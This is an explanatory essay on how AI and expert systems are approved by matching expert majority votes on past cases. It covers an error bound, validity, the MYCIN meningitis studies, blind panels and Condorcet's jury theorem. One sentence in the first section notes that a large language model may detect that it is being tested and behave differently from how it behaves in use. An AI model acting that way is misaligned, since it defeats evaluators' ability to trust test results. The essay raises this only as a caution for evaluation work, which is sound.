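# Approving AI systems on past inputs and expert majority votes: what such tests show and miss

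## What it means to approve a system on past cases and expert votes

Organisations usually test software before letting it make decisions, and one method is used across medicine, driving, programming and office work. Someone collects past inputs, such as patient charts, driving logs or closed software issues. Experts judge the right answer to each one, and the majority decides where they differ. If the system matches the majority often enough, the organisation approves it and starts using it.

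The method is popular because a wrong answer on a past case harms nobody, a test on stored inputs takes days instead of months, and rival systems can be compared on exactly the same cases. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) trace the central place of such testing in machine learning to the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA, tired of the field's grand promises, began to set concrete problems with public data and score the results on further data that the builders had not seen.

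### The procedure

A landlord with ten thousand flats might want a program to sort tenants' text messages about repairs into "send someone today" or "can wait".

The staff pull 1,000 messages from last year's records to form the test set, the fixed collection of past inputs on which the landlord will judge the program. Three experienced repair managers separately read every message and label it "today" or "can wait". With three people and two possible answers, at least two always agree, and their answer becomes the majority label. (Voting is the most common way to merge several people's labels, according to *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025). The managers could also have discussed each disputed message until they agreed, which is called adjudication.) The program then sorts the same 1,000 messages and gives the majority label on 970 of them. Its agreement score, the share of test cases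 on which it matches the panel's majority, is 97%. The landlord had required 95%, so the program passes. On Monday it is deployed, which means it starts sorting live messages from real tenants.

When an answer is long, such as a letter or a code fix, experts cannot write down a single right answer in advance. The panel instead votes on whether the system's answer is acceptable, and the calculation stays the same.

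The reference standard is whatever a tester treats as the right answer when scoring. Software engineers have a related term, the test oracle, for whatever decides if an output is acceptable. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues observe that an oracle that always gives the right answer is unknowable except in trivial cases, and that a person has to judge when nothing better is available. The landlord's reference standard is the majority label. Using what the plumber found on opening the wall instead would have made it an outcome standard, one based on what later proved true.

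The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, uses the phrase "reference standard" more strictly. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines it as the "best available method" for establishing whether the patient has the condition. The definition comes from STARD, a reporting guideline that Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended to AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. An expert panel may be able to construct a reference standard by setting clinical criteria independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen. If nobody can construct one, the FDA asks manufacturers to report only "agreement" and to drop the usual terms for accuracy, because "two tests could agree and both be wrong." By this rule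 the landlord's 97% is a figure for agreement, since having three managers read a text message is not the best available way to find out whether a pipe has split.

### From "passed" to "will work"

The landlord has no interest in last year's messages as such. The 97% matters for what it seems to promise about next year's, and getting from the one to the other takes an argument with five premises:

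1. The past inputs resemble the future ones.
2. The majority is right.
3. Agreement with the experts shows competence.
4. The system's answers do not alter what it meets next.
5. The system behaves under test as it does in use.

Any of these can fail while the score stays at 97%. If the landlord fitted heat pumps in the spring, last year's messages contain no complaints about them, and the mix of inputs no longer matches the mix in the test set (an input shift). Or perhaps all three managers took "small damp patch by the window" for condensation, and a plumber later found a leak. This is a shared error. All three made the same mistake for the same reason, so counting their votes doesn't remove it.

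The premise about competence is easier to overlook. A program might score 97% by reacting to capital letters and exclamation marks, because frightened tenants typed that way last year and the managers marked their messages urgent. Such a program couldn't judge repairs, and it would miss a calm, normally punctuated message saying that the hallway smells of gas.

Unlike recorded messages, new messages from live tenants depend on how the program answered earlier ones. A tenant whose request is put off writes again, perhaps with a worse leak, and neighbours soon learn which words get a plumber sent. The landlord can assume that a simple sorting program behaves the same way in testing and in use, because it can't tell the two apart. The developer of a large language model can't assume this, because such a model may detect a test from the look of the questions.

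### What the agreement score measures

For answers that are simply right or wrong, a short inequality puts a ceiling on the error rate in deployment:

$$\text{deployment error} \le D + M + G$$

*D* is the disagreement: the share of test cases on which the system departs from the majority label. *M* is the panel's error, the share of test cases on which the majority label is itself wrong. *G* is the deployment gap, meaning the system's error rate in deployment minus its true error rate on the test set. (*G* can be negative, if the live inputs turn out easier.)

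If the system is wrong on a test case, either it disagreed with the majority or the majority was wrong too, so its true error on the test set is at most *D* + *M*. Adding *G* gives a bound on its true error in deployment, by the definition of *G*. The first step is a triangle inequality, since the distance from system to truth is at most the distance from system to panel plus the distance from panel to truth. *Domain Adaptation* (2009) uses the same inequality to relate a model's error on one source of inputs to its error on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a similar bound with three parts: the error on the old inputs, a measure of how far the old and new inputs differ, and a remainder for whether any single rule could work for both.

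The agreement score is 100% minus *D*. It carries no information about *M*, because the scoring treats the majority label as the truth, or about *G*, because the live inputs have not arrived yet. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) also distinguish accuracy against the true answer, which nobody observes, from agreement with pooled human labels, and they complain that many benchmarks have confounded the two.

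*M* is not always tiny. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each human label as a measurement, a true value plus an error. It points out that much of the machine-learning literature assumes the error is random, when it often has a structure: some items are harder than others, some annotators are less reliable, and the same annotator varies from one occasion to the next. Voting tends to cancel random slips by different people, but not errors that cluster on the hard items.

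The program departed from the majority on 30 messages out of 1,000, so *D* is 3%. Suppose the landlord sends a plumber after every message and learns that the majority was wrong on 50, so *M* is 5%. With the same 97% agreement score, the program's true error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%, depending on how the 30 and the 50 overlap. If all 30 departures fell on messages where the majority was wrong, the program was right each time it departed, and its only mistakes are the 20 on which it followed the panel, or 2%. If none of them did, the program made 30 mistakes of its own and repeated all 50 of the panel's, or 8%.

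There is a respectable argument for the lower end. Xu and colleagues prove that a system's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with an imperfect reference, provided that, on the cases the reference gets wrong, the system gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. With two possible answers, this means being right on more than half of the panel's mistakes. Their theorem would put the landlord's program below 3% true error. But the condition is hard to meet here. The program would have to correct more than 25 of the panel's 50 mistakes, and it disagreed with the panel only 30 times, so nearly every disagreement would have to be a correction. A program that learned from plumbers' findings might manage that, but there is little reason to expect it from one that learned from the managers' own past decisions.

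Then come the heat pumps. Say that 15% of live messages are of a kind absent from the test set and that the program errs on 30% of those, while on the familiar 85% it does exactly as well as it did in the test. The deployment error then lies between

0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 30% = 6.2%

and

0.85 × 8% + 0.15 × 30% = 11.3%.

A landlord who read the score as "wrong three times in a hundred" will get between two and nearly four times as many errors. A larger test set would not have given much warning of this. With 1,000 messages, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of about one percentage point either way around *D*, and 10,000 would reduce that to a third of a point. But another 9,000 messages from last year would still include none about heat pumps, and the same three managers would misread the same damp patches. The FDA guidance says more generally that adding subjects to a study does not reduce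 bias.

All of this treats every error as equally bad. Suppose the panel marked 200 of the 1,000 messages as urgent. One program's 30 disagreements could all be false alarms, in which case the landlord pays for 30 unnecessary visits. Another's could all be urgent messages that it put off, 15% of the urgent total, possibly including a gas leak. If a missed emergency is fifty times as bad as a wasted visit, the second program does fifty times the damage of the first with the same score. This is a good reason to follow the FDA in reporting agreement on the positives and on the negatives separately. The first program would get 100% on the positives and 96.25% on the negatives, and the second would get 85% and 100%.

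Averages can hide this in practice too. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collect 28 cases in which systems tested well but weren't useful in the real world. One is a widely deployed hospital program from the health-records company Epic, meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal validation, yet it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj chose their cases to make an argument, so the collection doesn't show how common such failures are, but it does show that a strong internal result doesn't rule them out.

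### Validity and reliability

A score is valid for a conclusion if it supports that conclusion. Validity in this sense is a property of the step from score to conclusion, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and worthless for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this step in logical form, with the conclusion following from the score together with certain assumptions. Without any one of those assumptions, the conclusion no longer follows. They cite the measurement theorist Kane, who compared the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can be enough to make the whole bridge fail.

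They also set out what each kind of conclusion requires. To infer a system's average error on further inputs from the same source, it is enough that the test data had no influence on the system and that the cases are numerous and drawn independently from that source. Approval is a decision, so it also requires a rule for acting on the scores that reflects real costs, treats subgroups fairly and doesn't harm the wider system around it. Their example of a score that supports one conclusion but not another comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, the models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new one, but their ranking held. The old scores therefore supported conclusions about which model was better, but not about any particular error rate, which is what approval against a fixed bar depends on.

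Reliability is a separate property and easier to achieve. A score is reliable if repeating the test gives the same result. Here, that means the score is still about 97% if the landlord runs the program again or brings in a second trio of managers. Such repetition doesn't show whether the labels are right, because a second trio with the same training will misread the same damp patches.

Many current tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) are graded automatically by a fixed rule, which always gives the same result the same verdict. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines several widely used tests of this kind and argues that a score of, say, 82% does not establish 82% of the intended ability, because nobody has yet assessed whether the rule captures that ability. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that putting two systems through the same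 procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement.

Even an accurate count can mislead. California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are the times when the automated system gave up control or the human driver took it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain that a low disengagement rate does not show that a car is safer, because each company picks its own routes and testing strategy, so the rate reflects the roads as well as the software.

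*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles, 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 12.3% of cases the builders took their test items solely from readily available data, and another 27.0% did so in part. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because they depend on expert judgement. On the 46 papers that two reviewers read independently, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

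## Comparison with expert answers: the MYCIN studies

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics, and tested it three times against specialists' opinions. They recorded each test's flaws before designing the next, so the project shows unusually clearly how far expert approval can be relied on.

Doctors have to treat a severe infection before they know its cause, because the evidence is nearly always incomplete for the first 24 to 48 hours. They choose drugs that will work against several likely or especially dangerous organisms, which they call "covering for" them. MYCIN made the same kind of choice by asking the doctor 50 or 60 questions and applying about 450 if-then rules to a list of 120 organisms.

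### The bacteraemia studies

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) through MYCIN, correcting its rules as they went. The project's specialists liked its advice, but the team recalls in *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of its book on MYCIN, that praise from colleagues seemed too weak a basis for publication. Edward Shortliffe therefore designed a formal test for his 1974 dissertation. Five infectious-disease doctors at Stanford each ran the first of 15 cases through MYCIN and read printouts of the other 14. Their overall approval was just under 75%.

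Nobody knew whether 75% was a good score. The doctors complained that they couldn't adequately assess a patient from a printout. They also worked where the program was developed, and critics pointed out that prescribing habits and drug resistance vary by region.

For the second study, in the mid-1970s, the team recruited five evaluators from Stanford and five from elsewhere and paid them a small fee. It sent them the charts of 15 bacteraemia patients up to the treatment decision. Some evaluators took more than a year to reply. The team had improved the rules considerably since the first study, but the approval rate was again about 75%.

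The team had wanted a majority of experts to approve MYCIN's advice in at least 90% of cases before any doctor used it on real patients. MYCIN fell short, either because it was not good enough or because the specialists would not have approved of one another's advice much more often. The two studies couldn't show which, because they tested only MYCIN's advice. The evaluators also knew that they were judging a program. One objected that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and that one would have to see such a patient to judge. A human consultant working from the same chart would have had the same problem.

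### The blind meningitis study

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems. A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from the past charts of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The cases were deliberately hard and varied, and had to include one to three viral cases and at least one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous case. The written summary of each patient stopped where treatment began.

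Five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for all ten patients from these summaries, with no time limit and any textbooks they liked. MYCIN did the same. The treatments the patients had actually received at the county hospital made up a tenth set.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They received them in random order and in a uniform format, without being told that a program had produced some of them. Yu's team asked each judge to write his own recommendation for each patient and then rate the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The team counted the first two ratings as acceptance. Each prescriber thus received 80 ratings, eight for each of ten patients.

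| Prescriber | Ratings accepting (of 80) | Cases accepted by a majority (of 10) | Cases in which a treatable organism was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
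| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5% acceptable ratings against MYCIN's 65%, and a majority of judges accepted their prescriptions in 44% of cases against MYCIN's 70%. Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN compared favourably with the Stanford specialists, which seems fair. Claiming that it was better than all of them would need more evidence, because it led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The statistical test found significant differences (F = 3.29, p < 0.01), but it tested whether all ten prescribers, including the student, were equal. Its degrees of freedom, 9 and 70, are consistent with an analysis of 80 totals, one for each pairing of a prescriber with a judge. Such an analysis accounts for chance in the selection of the eight judges but not of the ten patients.

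The voting rule also affected the result. Approval required five of the eight judges, and MYCIN lost one case on a 4 to 4 split after recommending penicillin for meningococcal meningitis. Four judges would also have given penicillin. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's advice unacceptable. One more vote in its favor could have raised MYCIN's total from seven cases to eight. MYCIN lost two other cases in which it recommended penicillin, one for group B *Streptococcus* and one for *Listeria*, and most judges preferred two drugs. In all three cases, penicillin covered the organism that turned out to be responsible.

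Faculty 3 and the actual treatment each received 46 acceptances, but Faculty 3 won a majority in four cases and the actual treatment in seven. A majority rule treats a 5 to 3 vote like a unanimous one, so a prescriber could win seven cases with as few as 35 acceptances or as many as 68. The county doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug, or none, would have been enough. Perhaps several judges found such broad treatment acceptable but not ideal, which is enough to win a vote. It is also easy to confuse the share of ratings with the share of cases. MYCIN's 65% is a share of ratings, but Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, gives it as a share of cases.

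### How far the judges agreed

Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the 800 ratings in 1979, and *The Problem of Evaluation* includes his findings. Two judges picked at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59.1% of the time. This is worse than it sounds, because two people tossing coins agree half the time. The judges accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, or 53.5%. If they had handed out acceptances at that rate without looking, two of them would have agreed in 0.535² + 0.465² = 50.2% of cases. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, describes a standard correction for chance, the kappa statistic, where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>c</sub> the agreement expected by chance:

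$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c} = \frac{0.591 - 0.502}{1 - 0.502} \approx 0.18$$

That is much closer to chance (0) than to perfect agreement (1), so the judges agreed only a little about what good treatment was.

Letsinger also found that 53 of the 100 prescriptions had no two-thirds majority in either direction, because three, four or five of the eight judges accepted them. He then looked for a cause of the disagreement that would let him correct the scores. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly across cases and prescribers, so a few unusual ones did not account for most of it. Pairs of judges with similar leniency agreed hardly more often than other pairs (a rank correlation of 0.04), so differences in leniency explained little of it. There were slight signs of rival schools of thought, but they were too weak to explain much.

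Carelessness explains only a little of the disagreement. In 15 ratings a judge rejected a treatment identical to his own, and in 22 a judge gave identical treatments different marks. Some judges apparently reacted to the doses, which they could see, although they were told to rate only the choice of drugs. Most of the disagreement therefore looks like real differences of opinion about hard cases. Yu and colleagues thought more routine cases would have produced more consensus, since in six of the ten cases studied no organism was visible in the first smear of spinal fluid.

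Disagreement among judges also makes prescribers' scores more alike. If the judges had agreed no more often than chance, everyone's score would have moved towards 40 out of 80, and nobody could have used the scores to tell the professors from the student. The study did separate the student from the rest, but similar scores in the middle of the table are weak evidence of similar skill.

Letsinger also scored the judges as prescribers. When a judge's own recommendation matched one of the ten prescriptions, Letsinger scored it using the other judges' ratings of that prescription. The judges' mean score was 69.9%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN, which had ranked first among the prescribers. This makes MYCIN's first place less impressive, but the comparison favors the judges because they could have read the ten prescriptions before settling on their own.

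### Outcomes or opinions

Before the studies, the team had to decide what would count as a right answer. It could judge MYCIN by outcomes, such as the organism that the laboratory eventually grew or the patient's recovery, or by what experts would do with the information that MYCIN had. It chose the experts. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains that advice matching theirs therefore counted as correct "even if both MYCIN and the experts turned out to be wrong."

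There is a good case for having specialists judge MYCIN's advice. Suppose MYCIN covers the four most likely bacteria and the laboratory then grows a rare fifth one that no specialist had expected. Marking MYCIN wrong would count bad luck as an error. Survival is also a flawed standard, because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover despite a poor one. In a study of past charts, moreover, nobody had taken MYCIN's advice, so no recovery could be credited to it. Checking only whether the drugs covered the organism favors overprescribing. A doctor who gave every patient every antibiotic would never miss a treatable infection, and the county hospital's heavy prescribing was perfect by that measure. Someone has to weigh the likely organisms against the side effects, and specialists are the obvious people to do it.

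This argument is hard to fault for a single patient, but it is weaker for a score over many patients because luck tends to even out. A very unusual infection can mislead everyone who prescribes for that patient. If one prescriber misses treatable organisms more often than others across several hundred of the same patients, poor choices are a better explanation than bad luck.

The meningitis study contains a small warning about relying on opinion alone. In a case of tuberculous meningitis, five of the ten prescribers gave nothing effective against tuberculosis. Only five prescribers missed anything at all, so they must be the same five: Faculty 1, Faculty 2, the fellow, the resident and the student. That list includes the three humans whom the judges rated highest. Faculty 5, whose prescriptions won a majority in only three cases, missed nothing. Ten patients are far too few to show that approval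 and effectiveness generally come apart, but here they did. Had those five prescribers been the panel, they would probably have voted down the tuberculosis drugs, and MYCIN would have lost the case for being right. (How often a majority goes wrong in this way depends on how far its members' errors coincide.)

Yu and colleagues reported both the judges' ratings and whether each prescription covered the organism eventually identified. MYCIN did well on both tests, which have different weaknesses.

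### Answer key, blind judge and yardstick

Experts can have three separate roles in a test like this, and people often fail to distinguish them when they say that a system "matches experts".

A system can be tested by comparing its answers with an expert's. Any other answer then counts as an error, even a reasonable one. This is harsh in a field where one doctor may choose ampicillin and another penicillin for equally good reasons. Preece, drawing on O'Keefe, Balci and Smith (1987), considers an expert's opinion a suitable standard if the system is supposed to emulate that particular expert, but thinks it may be a poor one otherwise, since all humans are fallible.

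Experts can also judge answers without knowing who gave them. A judge can accept an answer he wouldn't have chosen himself, and blinding keeps his feelings about computers out of the score, but it can't remove a mistaken medical belief that all the judges hold. MYCIN didn't score higher when the judges were blinded. Majorities approved its advice in about 75% of the bacteraemia cases, when the judges knew its source, and in 70% of the meningitis cases, when they didn't. The diseases, patients and judges were all different, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of blinding, but it gives no sign that prejudice had lowered MYCIN's score.

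Giving experts the same test restored MYCIN's reputation. The specialists did no better than the program, and the team concluded that its 90% target "may have been unrealistic". No faculty member reached 90%. *The Problem of Evaluation* puts the best faculty ratings at 70% to 80%, although the published table shows none above 62.5%.

Rushby concludes that where experts agree with each other only 70% of the time, nobody should expect a system to agree with one of them 90% of the time. He adds that the fair comparison may be with the people who do the job now, who are often not experts. A ward that would otherwise rely on the resident, who scored 45%, has reason to consider a program that scored 65%. He also wants developers to choose the comparison before they start building. The Stanford team set a standard, missed it and then revised it. It had good reasons and published them, but a less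 scrupulous developer could revise the standard after any disappointing score.

Expert performance shows what is achievable, but that level may still be unsafe. If specialists reject almost half of one another's prescriptions, some of those prescriptions may be bad, and matching the specialists is a modest achievement. Or the judges may be too inconsistent to recognise good treatment, in which case the test needs better judges or a better reference standard, and lowering the passing score would not fix it. We can't distinguish these situations from the ratings alone.

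### What remained before use

The team never regarded expert ratings as enough for release. *The Problem of Evaluation* sets out nine stages for a program of this kind:

1. Design it, and state the long-range goals and how to measure success.
2. Build a prototype to show that the idea is feasible.
3. Refine it on informal test cases.
4. Evaluate its decisions formally.
5. Evaluate whether the intended users accept it.
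6. Run it as a service for an extended period in a trial setting.
7. Carry out follow-up studies of its usefulness on a large scale.
8. Adapt the program for wide distribution.
9. Release it, with firm plans for maintenance.

The meningitis study belongs to stage 4. The stages follow this order partly to help the team find faults. If tests have already shown that a program decides well and doctors then refuse to use it, the team can look for the fault in the wording, the keyboard or the time the program takes.

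This reasoning has a gap, because the quality of a decision depends on what people type in. In the study, MYCIN worked from careful, complete summaries. A busy doctor on a ward might skip a finding or misread a question, and the program had only partial protection against such errors. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, once deliberately entered that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted the answer. A program could therefore pass stage 4 and still give bad advice at stage 5.

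Yu and colleagues list other open questions, including cost, legal implications, the effect on patient care and whether practising doctors would accept the program. They also say that tests on several hundred further cases, some followed prospectively, confirmed MYCIN's competence, but they give no figures.

The ward trial never took place. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book, the project retired its infectious-disease rules in 1978, a year before the meningitis results appeared in print. Funding for the medical side had ended after three years, and the medical collaborators were moving on to other work. The program ran only on expensive research computers. Doctors had to type answers to its many questions, including some about facts already stored on other computers in the same building, when they could have phoned a specialist. The team had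 assumed that doctors would adopt a tool if the need for it and its performance were both proven, and later called this assumption naive.

Preece concludes that MYCIN's early evaluation did not reveal flaws that would make the system fail in the field. This criticism fits XCON, a program for configuring computers that he also discusses, because its test cases covered too little. But MYCIN was never used in the field, and its evaluators had said plainly that they were testing something else.

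### Panels modelled on the Turing test

The MYCIN team called its method a variant of Alan Turing's proposed test, in which a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. MYCIN's judges also didn't know which advice came from the machine, but they rated the advice instead of guessing its source.

Few developers followed the example at first. *Validation of Expert System Performance* (1986), a technical report from Virginia Tech, describes earlier testing of expert systems as mostly "ad-hoc, informal, and in some cases of dubious value." The 1987 article by O'Keefe, Balci and Smith grew out of that report. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) recall in *Expert System Verification and Validation* that the article defined verification as "building the system right". Validation, the harder task, means checking whether it is the right system.

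Preece reports that the 1987 article proposes blind comparison as the alternative to using experts as an answer key when no objective standard exists. Outside experts compare human and machine solutions, and the machine passes if they find no difference. One proposed test computes a confidence interval for the average difference and accepts the system if the interval includes zero.

Under that rule, a system that is worse than the experts is more likely to pass if it is tested on fewer cases. Suppose judges mark a system 8 points below human experts on average, on a 100-point scale, and the difference varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20. With 10 cases, the 95% interval for the average difference runs from about −22 to +6, so the system passes, but with 100 cases it runs from about −12 to −4 and the same system fails. It would be safer to set in advance how far below the experts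 a system may score, and to approve it only if the whole interval lies above that limit.

Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, turned the blind panel into a complete procedure. Their method generates test cases, whereas the MYCIN team took them from charts. Several experts and the system then solve every case. The same experts rate all the solutions, which are mixed together with the names removed, so they unknowingly rate their own as well. They also state how certain they are of each rating.

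The ratings do not count equally. For each case the method estimates every expert's competence from his behaviour. An expert loses weight if he answered "I don't know", if he gave his own anonymous solution a bad mark after seeing the others, or if his colleagues marked it down. The system's validity on case *j* is then a weighted average:

$$v_j = \frac{\sum_i k_{ij}\,c_{ij}\,r_{ij}}{\sum_i k_{ij}\,c_{ij}}$$

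Here *k* is expert *i*'s estimated competence on the case, *c* his certainty and *r* his rating of the system's solution, all between 0 and 1. Suppose two hesitant experts accept the solution (competence 0.4, certainty 0.5, rating 1) and a strong one rejects it (competence 0.9, certainty 1, rating 0). A majority vote accepts it two to one, but the weighted score is 0.4 / 1.3, or 0.31.

Weighting helps when the weak experts know they are weak, but it can do harm when they share a confident mistake, because part of each expert's competence score comes from his colleagues. If two experts reject the third one's correct solution, his weight falls and he has less influence on the verdict about the system.

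Averaging over all the cases gives an overall validity for users, and averaging over the cases in which a particular rule was used gives a validity for that rule. The final step is to find the "guilty" rules, those used in any case where the experts rated a human solution above the system's, and rewrite them to produce the preferred solution. The whole procedure can then be repeated. This is a sensible way to repair a program, but a higher score on the same cases with the same experts is no longer independent evidence, because their ratings have shaped the rules.

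Knauf and colleagues openly assume that the expert panel is omniscient as a team, even though no single member is. They distinguish the gap between the true answers and the experts' answers from the gap between the experts' answers and the system's, and they say that humans cannot bridge the first. Their procedure measures only the second gap, as did the MYCIN team's evaluation when it defined "correct" as agreement with experts.

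Generating the cases is also difficult. Michels, Abel and colleagues, in *Investigating the Validity of a Test Case Selection Methodology*, tested this step on a program that identifies 65 Florida birds. Testing every combination of inputs would have taken about 35 billion cases. Their tool reduced these to 317 cases that should lead to an identification and 1,063 that should not. The researchers planted errors in copies of the program, one at a time, and the two sets together caught all but three. One of the missed errors was a deleted rule. The tool derives its cases from the rules of the program under test, so it cannot derive a case from a missing rule. The researchers had no access to a bird expert and used the original program as the answer key.

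## When a majority of experts is right

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published a mathematical reason to expect a group to do better than its members. Few people would go as far as believing literally in the omniscient panel that Knauf and colleagues assumed.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and a group decides by majority. Condorcet's theorem has two conditions. Each voter must be right with the same probability *p*, which has to be more than one half, and the voters' errors must be independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. A majority of an odd number *n* of voters is then right with probability

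$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

This rises as *n* grows and approaches 1. With five experts who are each right 80% of the time, exactly three are right in 20.48% of cases, exactly four in 40.96% and all five in 32.77%. The majority is therefore right in 94.2% of cases. (If *p* is below one half, the theorem runs backwards and every extra pair of voters makes the group worse.)

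We can usually assume that specialists do better than a coin flip across their whole field. Independence is harder to ensure. Testers often try to achieve it by having the experts label cases separately, as the landlord's three repair managers did. This stops the experts from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that their votes can still be correlated through common causes. They may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts, or sat in the same hot room. If one expert gets a case wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading, and therefore that the others are wrong too.

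### What a shared error does to the majority

Suppose that on 10% of cases something misleads all the experts into giving the same wrong answer. If each expert is still right on 80% of all cases, each must be right on 0.8 / 0.9 = 88.9% of the other 90%. If their errors on those cases are independent, a majority of five is right on 98.8% of them. The majority is therefore right on 0.9 × 98.8%, or about 89%, of all cases.

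| Experts on the panel | Majority right, all errors independent | Majority right, shared error on 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

In court, and on many expert panels, everyone judges from the same body of evidence. Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that, as such a panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If that probability is 90%, no number of additional experts lifts the majority's accuracy above 90%.

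When the jury theorem is applied to one case at a time, the experts' errors may well be independent, because everyone has the same chart. But if the chart is misleading, each expert is more likely to be wrong than right, so the theorem's competence condition fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. If each expert independently reads a misleading chart correctly 40% of the time, a majority of five gets only 32% of such cases right, so a single expert would be the better judge.

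A system that has learned to copy the majority of five experts perfectly has an agreement score of 100%, yet it is wrong on about 11% of cases. Everyone was misled on 10% of cases, and at least three experts made separate mistakes on another 1%. In the earlier inequality, *D* is zero and *M* is 11%. A system that was right on every case would score 89%, so a customer who required 95% would reject it and buy the system that copies the majority.

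In this example, a tester who checks only the split verdicts will miss most of the errors. The five experts are unanimous on about 60% of cases, and one in six of those verdicts is wrong. When they split, the majority is wrong only 2.6% of the time. The shared error also makes the panel look more reliable, because two experts agree on 82% of cases, compared with 68% if all their errors were independent. Real shared errors are rarely this complete, and someone usually dissents. Still, a tester can't tell from the votes alone whether experts agree often because they are good or because they make the same mistakes.

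The same problem arises when developers replace the experts with AI models. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models from different companies judged whether medical answers were appropriate. All four approved the same 31 answers, but the stricter of two clinicians accepted only 74% of those, and the other accepted 84%. The sample is small, and unanimity was still the AI panel's most informative signal, but the models' votes were clearly not independent.

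### What a vote discards

A majority rule, like the one used with MYCIN's judges, treats a 4 to 3 vote the same as a 7 to 0 vote, although the 7 to 0 vote is much stronger evidence. If each expert is right 80% of the time, errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, each vote multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In a 4 to 3 vote, three votes on each side cancel, and the remaining vote gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the label is right. In a 7 to 0 vote, the odds are 4<sup>7</sup> to 1, or about 16,000 to 1.

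A majority vote also discards the experts' reasons. Three of seven experts may have dissented because they noticed a faint line on the scan that the other four overlooked. The label still counts them as mistaken, just as if they had ticked the wrong box by accident, and a system that agrees with them is marked wrong.

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated how disagreement among experts affects scores. If three experts in five typically choose the majority label, another expert with similar training will match it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The expert's chance of matching it on at least 80 cases out of 100 is less than 1 in 50,000. A low score on such cases is therefore a poor measure of skill.

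They checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority label 95% of the time where the five had been nearly or fully unanimous, and 63% of the time where they had split 3 to 2. For one task, spotting support devices such as tubes, they also compared the radiologists with recent AI models using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. On the clear cases, the radiologists scored 0.98, more than 0.22 ahead of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. On the split cases, the radiologists fell to 0.72 while the models stayed at about 0.76. Averaging over all the cases would have made the models look much closer to the radiologists than they were on the clear ones.

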